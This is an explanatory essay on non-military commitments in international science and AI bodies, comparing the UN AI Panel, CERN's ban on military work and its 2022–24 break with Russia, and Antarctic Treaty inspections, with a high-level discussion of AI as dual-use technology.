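# Non-military commitments in international AI bodies, and how they hold when states compete

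## What a non-military commitment promises

A non-military commitment is a promise that an international body will stay out of military matters. Since the 1950s states have written such promises into treaties and the founding texts of laboratories and inspectorates, and in the 2020s they have done the same for several bodies that assess or govern artificial intelligence (AI). Some bind states under treaty law and others are only declarations. They vary considerably in their wording and in what they rule out.

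CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) states that the organization, a particle physics laboratory in Geneva, "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". In 2025 the United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a group of 40 experts who report each year on what research has found about AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) confine the Panel's activities to "the non-military domain".

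CERN has promised not to work for armies. The Panel's similarly worded promise rules out studying them, so the Panel is not allowed to write even a critical study of how armed forces use AI to pick targets, although such a study would serve no army.

### Three forms of commitment

| Form | What it forbids | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on military work | Research or services by the body for armed forces | Open research that armed forces can later read and use |
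| Scope exclusion | Any examination or regulation of military uses by the body | Every military use, as far as this body is concerned |
| Peaceful-use pledge | Military use, by states, of what they receive or declare | Civilian use of the same things, usually under inspection |

A ban on military work restrains the body itself, so its staff have to enforce it when they choose partners. The physicist John Ellis describes how CERN does this in a chapter of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by scientists who campaign for such bans. Talks with one institute ended after its staff revealed that they worked on military lasers, and talks with another ended when CERN's checks found work on ballistic missiles. At institutes that do both civilian and military research, CERN collaborates only with the civilian groups, which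 a fence across the campus separates from their military colleagues. Ellis does not name the institutes or their countries, so outsiders cannot check the stories. He also concedes that CERN can hardly monitor whether every visiting scientist keeps to its peaceful mission.

A scope exclusion places military questions outside one body's remit, and often out of public view, without restricting what armed forces do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exclusions for defence and national security recur across the AI laws in its sample, the clearest being in the European Union's AI Act. Governments often regulate the excluded uses through unpublished instruments, and outsiders cannot tell whether such rules exist, so the study leaves defence out of its own count. Some laws and treaties exempt security and intelligence activities as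 well as armed forces, which makes the clause a national security exemption.

Other forums may take up the military questions that a non-military body excludes. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe two, a group of government experts that has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 and a series of summits on responsible military AI. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the UN held its first meeting on military AI in general in June 2026, with three days of informal talks in Geneva. Bruun and colleagues nonetheless count the Panel among the efforts that bear on peace and security, because civilian AI also carries security risks, which a non-military body can still report on.

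In a peaceful-use pledge, the states make the promise. The best-known case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which *Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, discusses at length. The treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, but allows those states to produce enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials at the core of a bomb, so long as they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that the use is peaceful. The pledge therefore relies on inspectors. A body can also combine a peaceful-use pledge with a ban on military work. CERN has such a ban, and its agreements with non-member countries oblige them to use the results only for non-military purposes, though without inspectors.

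A body with civilian staff and a civilian purpose can still inspect military sites. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a civilian body, have gone into army depots to verify the destruction of chemical weapons. A rule excluding military matters from the organisation's scope would have made that work impossible.

### Dual-use technology and the civilian-military line

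All three forms assume that someone can tell military from civilian. This is difficult because almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, meaning it has both military and civilian applications.

Software security offers an example from AI. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model from the US company Anthropic. Given a short instruction and access to a program, the model reads the code, looks for possible flaws, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit (a method of breaking in). Anthropic did not train it for this; the ability came with better reasoning about code. A defender can use the report to repair the program, and an attacker can use it to break in.

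In spring 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to a model, for defensive work only. Mosk found that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. Attackers did not exploit more flaws in the firms' software than before. The defenders gained in this instance because the company chose who could use the model. The same model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, though nobody was defending the network.

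The work has since become cheap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system that found, confirmed and wrote repairs for 948 flaws in the Linux operating system for $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 each. Each flaw could let a user with limited rights gain higher ones. The system develops exploits as well as repairs, so a rule that allowed defensive work and forbade offensive work would have to allow some functions of a single tool and forbid others.

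Missiles are easier to limit by agreement than AI. Vaynman and Volpe explain why with two properties, which they assess for 24 technologies. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors must look closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and if it is also highly integrated, a close look exposes many other secrets.

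Long-range missiles are fairly easy to tell apart from space rockets. By the 1970s, American and Soviet space rockets stood above ground at launch centres, while the military missiles sat in underground silos at isolated ranges. Inspecting a rocket of this size also reveals little about the rest of an army, because such rockets have few uses beyond nuclear strike and space launch. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But nuclear technology is largely separate from other military and industrial activity, so states could tolerate intrusive inspection.

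AI has neither advantage. The features that make a system military are likely to be hidden in its code, and the same methods are used in logistics, intelligence, medicine and commerce. An inspector would need to examine a system's inner workings to learn what it is for, and could then learn far too much else. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and also place cyber weapons, drones and space systems in it. States have reached almost no arms control agreements on technologies in this zone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers who study a model's internal workings cannot yet produce evidence that all their colleagues would accept.

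The argument concerns arms control, and it applies unequally to the three forms. A laboratory can refuse a defence contract without inspecting anyone's code. A peaceful-use pledge for AI would face the full problem, because its value depends on verification. With a scope exclusion, the difficulty arises in drafting, when experts confined to civilian AI must decide whether a model that breaks into networks falls within their scope. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate what others do with such technology rather than what they possess. They acknowledge that a violation would then come to light only after the damage.

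Commercial practice further blurs the line between civilian and military AI. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites the public dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic over the terms for military use of Claude, the company's general-purpose model, which civilians also use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the department not to use Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

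### Why states accept the limit

States agree more easily when military AI is left out. Diplomats had been negotiating the Panel's terms since January 2025, and the explicit limit to non-military AI appeared in the third revision of the draft, on 24 June, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The General Assembly adopted the resolution two months later. By contrast, the talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade, and in 2025 delegates were still arguing over whether to include the word "lethal" in the description of their subject. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. Bruun and colleagues trace such disputes to each state's interest in how much the talks should cover. A panel with a military mandate could well have faced the same dispute.

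In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding propose that states cooperate first in fields where the benefits are clear and the security concerns small, naming farming, education, health, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity. The first four are plausible, but cybersecurity looks misplaced, given what a single model can now do for attackers as well as defenders.

Open publication is another reason for a non-military commitment. Scientists can publish everything if none of their work is secret, and requiring them to do so also helps keep secret work out. CERN's founders put the ban on military work and the duty to publish in the same sentence of the Convention, and Ellis regards the publication rule as a significant obstacle to military collaboration in its own right.

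The same openness lets rivals work together. Ellis says avoiding military research played a key part in making CERN a global centre, where some 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries run most of the experiments. Teams from India and Pakistan, from Iran and the United States, and until recently from Russia and Ukraine have worked there. Ellis defends the institution and does not compare it with laboratories that lack such a rule, so it is uncertain how much the ban contributed to these results.

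States also have a more self-interested reason to favor a civilian limit, since it keeps their own forces free of scrutiny. Chesterman observes that the more able states are to deploy military AI, the less willing they have tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments on it. A government with advanced military AI gives up nothing by agreeing to exclude military uses from a body's scope, and it avoids a good deal of scrutiny.

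### What puts a commitment under pressure

War between members, or between members and partners, is the hardest test of a non-military commitment. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's governing council decided not to renew its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes, although its rule on military work had not changed. DESY, a German accelerator centre with its own commitment to peaceful research, banned joint publications with scientists at sanctioned institutions and barred its staff from conferences those scientists attended. Altmann and colleagues oppose these measures and warn that excluded scientists may turn to military research, but they give no figures to support this.

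Spying threatens any arrangement that relies on inspection. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They accepted inspection anyway, partly because it would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

A body can run short of money if no one is obliged to fund it. CERN's members owe contributions in proportion to national income, and a member that falls too far behind can lose its vote. The Panel has no mandatory contributions. Its secretariat draws on existing UN resources, and the UN General Assembly only encourages states, companies and foundations to give. Funding can also draw civilian institutions towards defence. In 2024 the European Commission called for more research with both civil and military aims, and Bavaria passed a law that pushes its universities to cooperate with the army and rules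 out any ban on military research.

Dissatisfied governments can turn to rival institutions. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July 2026, offers states a venue outside the UN. The choice of forum has mattered in disarmament before, when supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions negotiated their treaties outside the UN.

### Four questions for any commitment

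1. What is in the text? Small differences count, even between languages. The French version of CERN's rule has the organisation refrain from any activity for military purposes, which is clearer than having "no concern" with military work. Position matters as well: CERN's rule is an article of a treaty, and the Panel's limit sits in the preamble of a resolution.

2. Who checks? It may be inspectors, the body's own managers or nobody. The Panel's resolution names no one to rule on whether a topic is military.

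3. Who is let in? Inclusivity covers states and also people outside government, and it extends to nominating, speaking and voting. CERN admits a new member only if every existing member agrees. In AI the gaps are wide: Chesterman cites a UN estimate from 2024 that seven states, the members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important governance initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none.

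4. Whose rights are protected? Civil liberties such as privacy, free expression and protection from arbitrary search can suffer at the hands of police and intelligence services as well as armies. A commitment that mentions only the military leaves domestic surveillance within a body's reach, while a national security exemption can take it out again. Inspection raises the matter from the other side, since the owner of a laboratory or a data centre may have a legal right to refuse a search.

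## The Antarctic Treaty and mutual inspection

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 commits its members to the peaceful use of a whole continent and requires every research station to admit inspectors. Member states send their own nationals to inspect one another's stations, whereas the IAEA employs its own inspectors.

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated the treaty. All twelve had done research in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide scientific programme. Seven claimed territory there, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlapped.

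### What the text forbids and permits

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty, which Press and McGee (2026) quote in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature". It lists bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests only as examples, so the ban also covers other military measures. The ban applies everywhere south of 60 degrees south, including the sea and the ice. A second paragraph lets states use military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose. A soldier's presence at a station is therefore not in itself a breach, and an inspector has to find out what the soldier is doing there. Article V also bans nuclear explosions and disposing of radioactive waste, but states may still run a reactor to power a station.

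Article IV leaves existing territorial claims in place and bars states from making new claims or enlarging old ones. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force counts for or against any claim, so a government gains no legal title by building or seizing a station on disputed ice.

Article VII lets observers check compliance with the treaty. The text printed in the United Nations Treaty Series gives them "complete freedom of access" to every part of the continent at any time, and to ships and aircraft where they load or unload. Governments must also give advance notice of their expeditions, their stations and any military personnel or equipment they intend to bring.

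Only some members have the right to inspect. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty counts 58 parties, the original 12 and 46 that joined later. Of these, 29 are consultative parties, which may send observers to inspect and take part in decisions. To gain this status, a country that joined later must conduct substantial research in Antarctica and get the agreement of all existing consultative parties. The other 29 parties have accepted the ban without the right to check compliance. They may attend the annual meeting but have no say in its decisions. Environmental groups and tour operators may attend by invitation and submit papers, but journalists may not attend.

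### An inspection from start to finish

William Muntean, a former US State Department official, led an American inspection in 2020 and describes it in *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In December 2019 the United States gave the other parties the names of its observers and their agencies, but did not say where they were going or what they wanted to see. The team combined security officials from the State Department and the Coast Guard with specialists in polar science and the environment. Before leaving, they read what the host countries had filed in the treaty's online information exchange.

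About 36 hours before reaching the first site, the American team told three stations to expect a visit. The treaty does not require this courtesy, which spares the scientists some disruption and lowers the risk of an accident on the way in. The Americans did not inform New Zealand, which claims the land where the stations stand.

The observers visited South Korea's Jang Bogo station, Italy's Mario Zucchelli station and a Chinese station under construction on Inexpressible Island. They also inspected a runway the Italians were building and a protected area. Staff let them into every part of each station. The observers found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. They met military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations, whose presence Article I allows.

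The inspectors found no breach of the peaceful-use rules. Their main concern was that an emergency at one of these stations could draw people and supplies away from McMurdo, the large American base about 200 miles from the Italian runway. They also pressed China to submit a final environmental evaluation for its new station, which China did in October 2021. The United States sent their report to the other parties and published it. Muntean is defending a method he practised himself, and the visit found nothing that would have seriously tested it.

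If the team had found a weapon, it could have done little beyond reporting it. *Antarctic Treaty*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that no administrative body oversees the treaty's implementation. The parties to a dispute can negotiate or go to arbitration, and the International Court of Justice can hear the case only if all of them agree. Since the annual meeting decides by consensus, an accused consultative party could presumably block a joint finding against itself. Enforcement would then depend on publicity and on how other governments chose to respond.

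The Secretariat had counted 60 inspections between 1961 and early 2024, according to CSIS. The United States conducted 17, more than any other country, and China conducted two. Britain's eight inspections covered 138 sites. Press and McGee report that many facilities are rarely inspected and some never have been, mostly because of the cost of ships and aircraft. Consultative parties have the same legal right to inspect, but they need polar transport to use it. Argentina and Chile have carried out all their inspections inside the areas they claim.

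Reporting under the treaty is in worse shape than inspection. Over the decade to 2023, only 10 of the 29 consultative parties filed their annual report every year. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. The treaty also requires governments to report their plans for military personnel and equipment, but hardly any do. These gaps weaken inspection too, because observers have less to compare with what they find.

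### The Falklands war

On 2 April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic. The islands lie north of the treaty area, but both countries had stations in Antarctica, and every British station was in territory that Argentina claimed. The Argentine military ran seven of Argentina's eight permanent stations.

Hansard (1982), the official record of the British parliament, records ministers answering questions about Antarctica by pointing to the treaty after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April. On 7 April, a member asked for extra protection for the territory, and the defence minister Peter Blaker replied that Article I prohibited military measures there and bound Argentina as well as Britain. The next day, the Foreign Secretary, Francis Pym, said that inspections supported the conclusion that Argentina was observing the treaty.

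In private the government was less certain. On 8 April the British embassy in Washington asked the Americans to seek a promise from Argentina that it would leave the British stations alone. By the end of the month the prime minister's office had received the Foreign Office's *Falklands* minute, in which a department lawyer discussed how a state of war would affect the treaty.

In a secret memorandum of 14 April, the U.S. Department of State judged an Argentine attack in Antarctica very unlikely unless Britain attacked there first. It put the chance at no more than one in ten even if fighting broke out around the Falklands, unless heavy naval losses drove Argentina to strike back wherever it could. On 2 May a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, killing 323 people. This was the kind of loss the department had in mind, but Argentina still did not attack the British stations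 in Antarctica.

Diplomacy under the treaty also continued. The consultative parties, which included both Argentina and Britain, opened talks on Antarctic minerals in Wellington on 14 June, the day the Argentine garrison in the Falklands surrendered. They drew up a framework for further discussions and agreed to meet again in January, as a minister reported in Hansard. In December another member of parliament asked why 132 Argentine military personnel were still in the territory Britain claimed. The minister replied, according to Hansard, that the two governments' relations in Antarctica followed the treaty, and quoted the paragraph that permits military personnel for peaceful work.

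The American memorandum gives four reasons for expecting restraint. Seizing the stations would bring no military advantage, and under Article IV it would not strengthen Argentina's claim. The 24 other parties, including the Soviet Union, would oppose an attack. Violence against unarmed scientists would draw wider condemnation than the invasion had. Argentina would also wreck an arrangement it had helped to negotiate, just as the members were working out rules on fish and minerals that favoured them over outsiders. Inspection is not among these reasons, at least in the declassified text, though it helped London believe that Argentina was keeping its word.

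### Satellites, krill and Ukraine

Today's disputes concern equipment whose purpose inspectors cannot determine by looking at it. China's Qinling station, which the Americans visited in 2020, opened in February 2024. The Soufan Center (2026), a US security research group, cites a warning that Qinling's satellite ground station could collect signals from Australia and New Zealand and track rockets launched there. It also cites a report that four older Chinese stations can serve as reference points for BeiDou, China's satellite navigation network. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), published by OSW, a Polish government-funded institute, also describes China's stations as important to its rivalry with the United States in space.

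These are statements about what the equipment could do. Navigation signals guide both research ships and missiles, and Article I does not settle whether a receiver that improves them is a military measure. The clean report from 2020 is of little help because the site was still under construction when the observers visited. Some accusations go further with less evidence. Alexander Gray, a former White House official, told the newsletter China Decoded that the US administration believed China had undeclared military staff at its stations, but he offered no evidence.

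The United States responded by using Article VII again, with a surprise inspection of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in East Antarctica in January 2026. Rivals were still admitting each other's inspectors about four years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. In *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*, Muntean (2026) interprets the inspection as a sign that the United States still finds the treaty useful. The parties welcomed the inspection report at their annual meeting in Hiroshima in May, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026).

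The treaty parties agree on much less when a decision needs everyone's consent. Canada, Belarus and Türkiye all asked at the Hiroshima meeting to become consultative parties, and none succeeded. The communiqué does not identify the objectors or give their reasons, so it is unclear whether the war in Ukraine played a part. Despite the war, Russia and Ukraine both attended, as did the United States, according to The Nation, a Thai newspaper.

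Conservation has stalled too. China and Russia opposed special protection for the emperor penguin, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*, although the same meeting created two new protected areas. A sister commission, which also decides by consensus, regulates fishing at sea. In October 2026 its talks ended without a new marine reserve for the tenth year in a row and without revised fishing rules for krill, the small crustaceans on which much Antarctic wildlife feeds, as Heilprin (2026) reports in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*. Marine life is China's main economic interest in the region at present, according to OSW. But the consensus rule also helps protect the peaceful-use pledge, because no majority at an annual meeting can loosen the ban on military measures.

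Outsiders learn about these disagreements late. Muntean notes in CSIS's *Governing Antarctica in 2026* (2026) that the meeting is closed to the public and that delegations generally avoid the press while it lasts. Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea have pushed for more openness. Walters reports in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (2026) that the minutes came out in June 2026, less than a month after the meeting, which was possibly the fastest release so far.

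### Low stakes or good design

One explanation for the treaty's survival is that nobody had much to gain by breaking it. The historian Beck describes how easily people dismiss the treaty as a limited agreement about a marginal area. The Soviet Union's behaviour fits this explanation. It resisted on-site inspection of national facilities throughout the period, yet accepted it in Antarctica, where it probably had little to hide. A 1981 CIA study, which the State Department quoted in its memorandum, also supports this explanation. According to the study, Argentina was more likely than perhaps any other country to abandon the treaty if someone threatened its position in the area it claimed, and a foreign project to extract resources there might have led it to use force. Argentine restraint in 1982 may have depended on nobody having found anything worth extracting.

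But low military value had not kept the peace before the treaty. Argentina and Britain clashed at Hope Bay, on the Antarctic Peninsula, in 1952, when the area had no more military value than in 1982. They were fighting over title to the land, which the treaty later prevented countries from gaining through activity there. Three of the four American reasons for expecting restraint in 1982 also rest at least partly on the treaty: Article IV, the opposition of the other parties, and the benefits Argentina would lose. The treaty seems to have worked largely by keeping the stakes low. It has worked less well where countries want things Article IV cannot take away, such as krill catches or good sites for satellite antennas.

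If the first explanation is right, and the treaty held because states gave up nothing they wanted, a similar promise about AI should hold only where states give up little, for example in a body that summarises civilian research. The treaty's success would then be no reason to expect armed forces to forgo an AI system that helps them win.

If the second explanation is right, the drafters of an AI agreement should look for an equivalent of Article IV, a rule that makes cheating pointless. Such a rule is hard to find. Title to land depends partly on recognition by other states, so they can cancel the gain from a claim by agreeing to ignore it, but a model that breaks into networks works whether or not anyone recognises it.

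Antarctic-style inspection is also poorly suited to AI. The dispute over ground stations is a milder form of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe for AI, where the military purpose is hidden in the code. Antarctic observers enter government stations on a continent without permanent inhabitants, whereas an AI inspector would often have to enter a company's data centre, which holds other people's private information.

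The procedure itself would be easier to copy. States could name their inspectors in advance, keep the destination secret, publish the findings, and let every member inspect for itself instead of relying on an agency. The American negotiators of 1959 hoped that Antarctica would give them practice for harder agreements with Moscow. Press and McGee credit the treaty with preparing the way for later inspection regimes, including the one in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed 28 years later in 1987. Rivals could also practice on AI facilities of little military value, though harder agreements might again take decades to follow.

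## CERN and the break with Russia

The Antarctic Treaty relies on inspectors to enforce its ban on military measures. CERN also bans military work but has no inspectors, and its founders relied largely on a duty to publish. Under these rules, the laboratory worked with Soviet and then Russian scientists from 1955, including throughout the Cold War. In 2022 its member states began to end that cooperation, citing the ban on military work in their resolutions.

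### How publication supports the ban

Article II of the CERN Convention limits the organization to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and related work. It bans military work and requires that the results of CERN's experiments and theory "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". Its second paragraph limits CERN to a short list of activities, such as running particle accelerators, studying cosmic rays and training researchers.

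An army that pays for research usually wants to keep the results from its enemies, but CERN has a duty to publish. If a defence ministry funded an experiment there, every other defence ministry could read the results at the same time. This duty also makes secret work harder to hide. The largest experiments each have up to 4,000 scientists, who expect to see their results in a journal and would probably ask about work that never appeared.

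Other articles of the Convention prevent some ways of evading the ban. Staff may not take instructions from any government. The Director-General may accept gifts only if the donor's conditions fit CERN's purposes. Any change to the Convention needs the written acceptance of every member state, so a majority that wanted defence contracts could not remove the ban on its own.

The duty to publish binds the laboratory but not the governments, which may withhold any information they consider sensitive for their own security. It also applies only to results. A physicist who learns at CERN to build fast, radiation-resistant electronics takes that skill home, and the duty does not cover how it is used afterwards.

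### From suspension to exclusion

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member. It could attend meetings of the Council, where each member state has one vote. It also had a five-year cooperation agreement with CERN from 2019. Russian institutes helped build the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main accelerator, and its detectors. Parts of one detector were made from more than a million brass shell casings from the Soviet Navy's wartime stock, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN.

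On 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine began, CERN (2022) suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutes. On 25 March the Council also stopped giving contracts to newcomers from Russian and Belarusian institutes, halted joint events and suspended each side's seats on the other's scientific committees. CERN's management had already stopped exchanging money, materials and staff with both countries.

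Meduza (2024), an independent Russian news outlet, reported that scientists who held CERN passes that spring and summer could keep working until 30 November 2024.

The cooperation agreement renewed automatically for another five years unless one side gave six months' notice. In June 2022 the Council declared, in CERN's *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), that it intended to let the agreement expire. It kept the option to reconsider if the situation in Ukraine changed.

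The LHC experiments meanwhile had their own dispute, over publications. Their papers usually list all members as authors, together with their institutes. Early in 2023 the experiments decided to omit the names of Russian and Belarusian institutes but keep their scientists as authors. In *A Science4Peace initiative*, Ali, Barone and colleagues (2024) called this discriminatory and preferred the solution of Belle II, an experiment in Japan, which dropped everyone's affiliation.

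The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024) describes the final decision, relying mostly on anonymous sources. In August 2023 CERN's management told the Council that about 850 Russian and Belarusian scientists still worked with the laboratory and that 55 of them were "mission critical" for running the LHC. The Council postponed its vote from October to December to consider what would happen to these scientists. On 15 December, in a secret ballot, 17 of the 23 member states voted to end the agreements. Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. The decision needed two-thirds of all members, or 16 votes, so if two more states had abstained, the agreements would have renewed automatically.

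CERN (2023) announced that cooperation with Belarus would end on 27 June 2024 and cooperation with Russia on 30 November 2024.

### Who had to leave

CERN excluded people based on their employer rather than their nationality, so a Russian physicist at a German university could stay, but a colleague doing the same work for a Moscow institute had to leave. Estimates of how many people lost access range from just over 400, in Swiss reporting, to roughly 500, which The Moscow Times (2024) reported two months before the deadline.

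About 90 scientists found new posts in Europe or the United States and kept their place at CERN. Joachim Mnich, the laboratory's director for research and computing, told Physics Today that a few dozen could not return to Russia or did not want to. Some had signed statements against the Russian government. CERN also gave priority to people who would be hard to replace on the accelerator and experiments. Scientists who found no new employer lost both their link to CERN and their visas.

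About 100 doctoral students had to leave. CERN let them use its data for another year to finish their theses. It also kept listing departing scientists as authors on publications for a year, as it does for anyone who leaves a collaboration. The laboratory and its partners had to replace Russia's planned contributions, which Mnich put at 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades.

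### Article II as a ground for exclusion

The Council began its resolutions of 8 March and 16 June 2022 with the same principles. It recalled that states founded CERN after the Second World War for the peaceful pursuit of science, quoted the ban on military work, and described collaboration across borders as a driver for peace. It then stated that "aggression of one country by another runs against the values" of the organization, and the measures against Russia followed from these principles.

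The Council did not accuse anyone of doing military work at CERN. It did not need to, because it could suspend Russia's observer status under its own rules of procedure and end the cooperation agreement by giving notice. Article II supported the decision as a statement of what CERN stands for. This is a broad use of the article, which restrains only "the Organization" and does not mention the conduct of a partner's government.

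CERN had excluded a country once before, in the 1990s, when it suspended cooperation with Yugoslavia during the Bosnian war following a UN Security Council decision. It did not do this over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan or the American-led war in Iraq. In 2022 CERN had no Security Council decision to follow, because Russia could veto one. The CERN Council instead cited a UN General Assembly vote in which all 23 CERN member states had condemned the invasion of Ukraine.

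Supporters of the exclusion argue that a laboratory founded for peace cannot work as usual with a state that has invaded its neighbour. Many Russian institutes had also publicly backed the war. A physicist in Kyiv quoted by The Geneva Observer said that continued cooperation would make Russia's crimes look legitimate. Ukrainian campaigners writing in ZN.UA, a Kyiv news outlet, see the claim that science is outside politics as a pretext for reversing the decision. Gerson Sher, a retired American official who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with Moscow, told Physics Today that the Cold War was a poor comparison because this is "a hot war". He expects cooperation to resume after the fighting.

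Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same founding purpose. Ali and colleagues argue that CERN exists to keep scientists working together while their governments quarrel. The exclusion punishes people who did not start the war, including some who signed petitions against it, and cuts them off from data and detectors they helped produce. It also gives other countries a reason to hesitate before investing in a project that may later expel them. John Ellis, the CERN physicist who described how the laboratory vets its partners, told the Geneva Observer that CERN's role as a force for peace "has been thrown away".

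Neither side has shown that its policy affects the war. The critics' prediction about investment is easier to check, and so far CERN has kept growing. CERN's *Our Member States* lists Estonia as joining in 2024 and Slovenia in 2025, for a total of 25 members. But both are European, and the critics worried mainly about Asia, Africa and Latin America.

Other projects kept their Russian partners. Russia still had a role in ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026). Russia is a full member of ITER, which probably makes it harder to remove than an outside partner whose agreement is about to expire.

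A narrower argument for exclusion fits Article II better. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian-born physicist on one of the LHC experiments, told Physics Today that Russian partner institutes worked on military and dual-use projects. CERN has turned other institutes away for that reason. The Council, however, ended cooperation with all of Russia's national institutes, whether or not they did defence research, and continued working with an international institute whose military connections Hryn'ova has since documented at length.

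### The exception for Dubna

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research is in Dubna, about 110 kilometres north of Moscow. The Soviet Union and its allies founded it in 1956 as their counterpart to CERN. It is an intergovernmental organization and has its own agreement with CERN. Its charter allows its results to be used only for peaceful purposes. CERN's spokesman, Arnaud Marsollier, said CERN treated the institute differently from Russian institutes because of its international status.

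That status is partly a formality. A CERN resolution of June 2022 noted that the Russian government provides most of the institute's money and has close ties to it. *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026) reports that Russia paid over 80 per cent of the budget in 2023 and that 93 per cent of the staff are Russian citizens. In seventy years the institute has had one director from outside Russia or the Soviet Union, a Hungarian who served from 1989 to 1991.

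In March 2022 the Council suspended the institute's observer status and barred new joint projects, but it postponed a decision on the agreement itself. In June 2024 a motion to exclude the institute fell short of the required two-thirds majority. Many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed it, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. Because the agreement renews itself unless one side gives notice, each abstention helped the institute. In *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session*, Director-General Gianotti (2024) confirmed that the institute's participation would continue and that the March 2022 restrictions would stay. The agreement now runs until January 2030.

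The vote came about a week after President Vladimir Putin visited Dubna with Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chair of Russia's Security Council. Putin said during the visit that joint work by science and industry was crucial for the country's security. Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine on the CERN Council, objected that some of the institute's research had military uses. The Hungarian delegate, László Lengyel, replied that he simply wanted to continue a collaboration that worked well.

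Marsollier described the remaining relationship as symbolic. CERN allows only existing projects and scientists who were already involved, which excludes new students. Still, Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research ‘deeply embedded’ in Russia’s military efforts* (2026) reported in April that 321 of the institute's scientists were associated with CERN, a large number for a symbolic relationship.

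Hryn'ova's case against the institute begins with its ties to missile makers in the same city. The Raduga design bureau and the factory that builds its cruise missiles are across the Volga from the institute. These missiles include the Kh-101, the type that struck a children's hospital in Kyiv in July 2024. Since the early 1990s, the heads of the institute, Raduga and the factory have sat on a board that coordinates investment in the city. Physicists from the institute teach at Dubna's university, which in 2009 sent about 10 per cent of its graduates to Raduga and 30 per cent to the institute.

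Some of the links are research projects, including work on a hydrogen-powered drone with one company and on a radiation detector with another, an affiliate of Rostec, Russia's largest arms group. The institute's research plan for 2016 listed Raduga as a participant in a shared computing project. The institute also reported in 2014 that its scientists had tested modules for a trigger system, the electronics that select which particle collisions to record. They ran some of the tests in a CERN beam and others at Raduga, where a military representative observed them. At least 80 of the institute's 212 Russian partners are under sanctions from one or more governments.

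These facts come largely from the institute's own publications and a book by Dubna's former mayor, so the links are hard to dispute, but they do not show that anything from CERN ended up in a missile. Hryn'ova also says the institute's cooperation made rapid improvements in Russian missiles possible, but she gives no direct evidence, and her figures on graduates predate the invasion by more than a decade. Her stronger point is that engineers who learn at CERN can teach or advise others in Dubna, which the duty to publish does not prevent.

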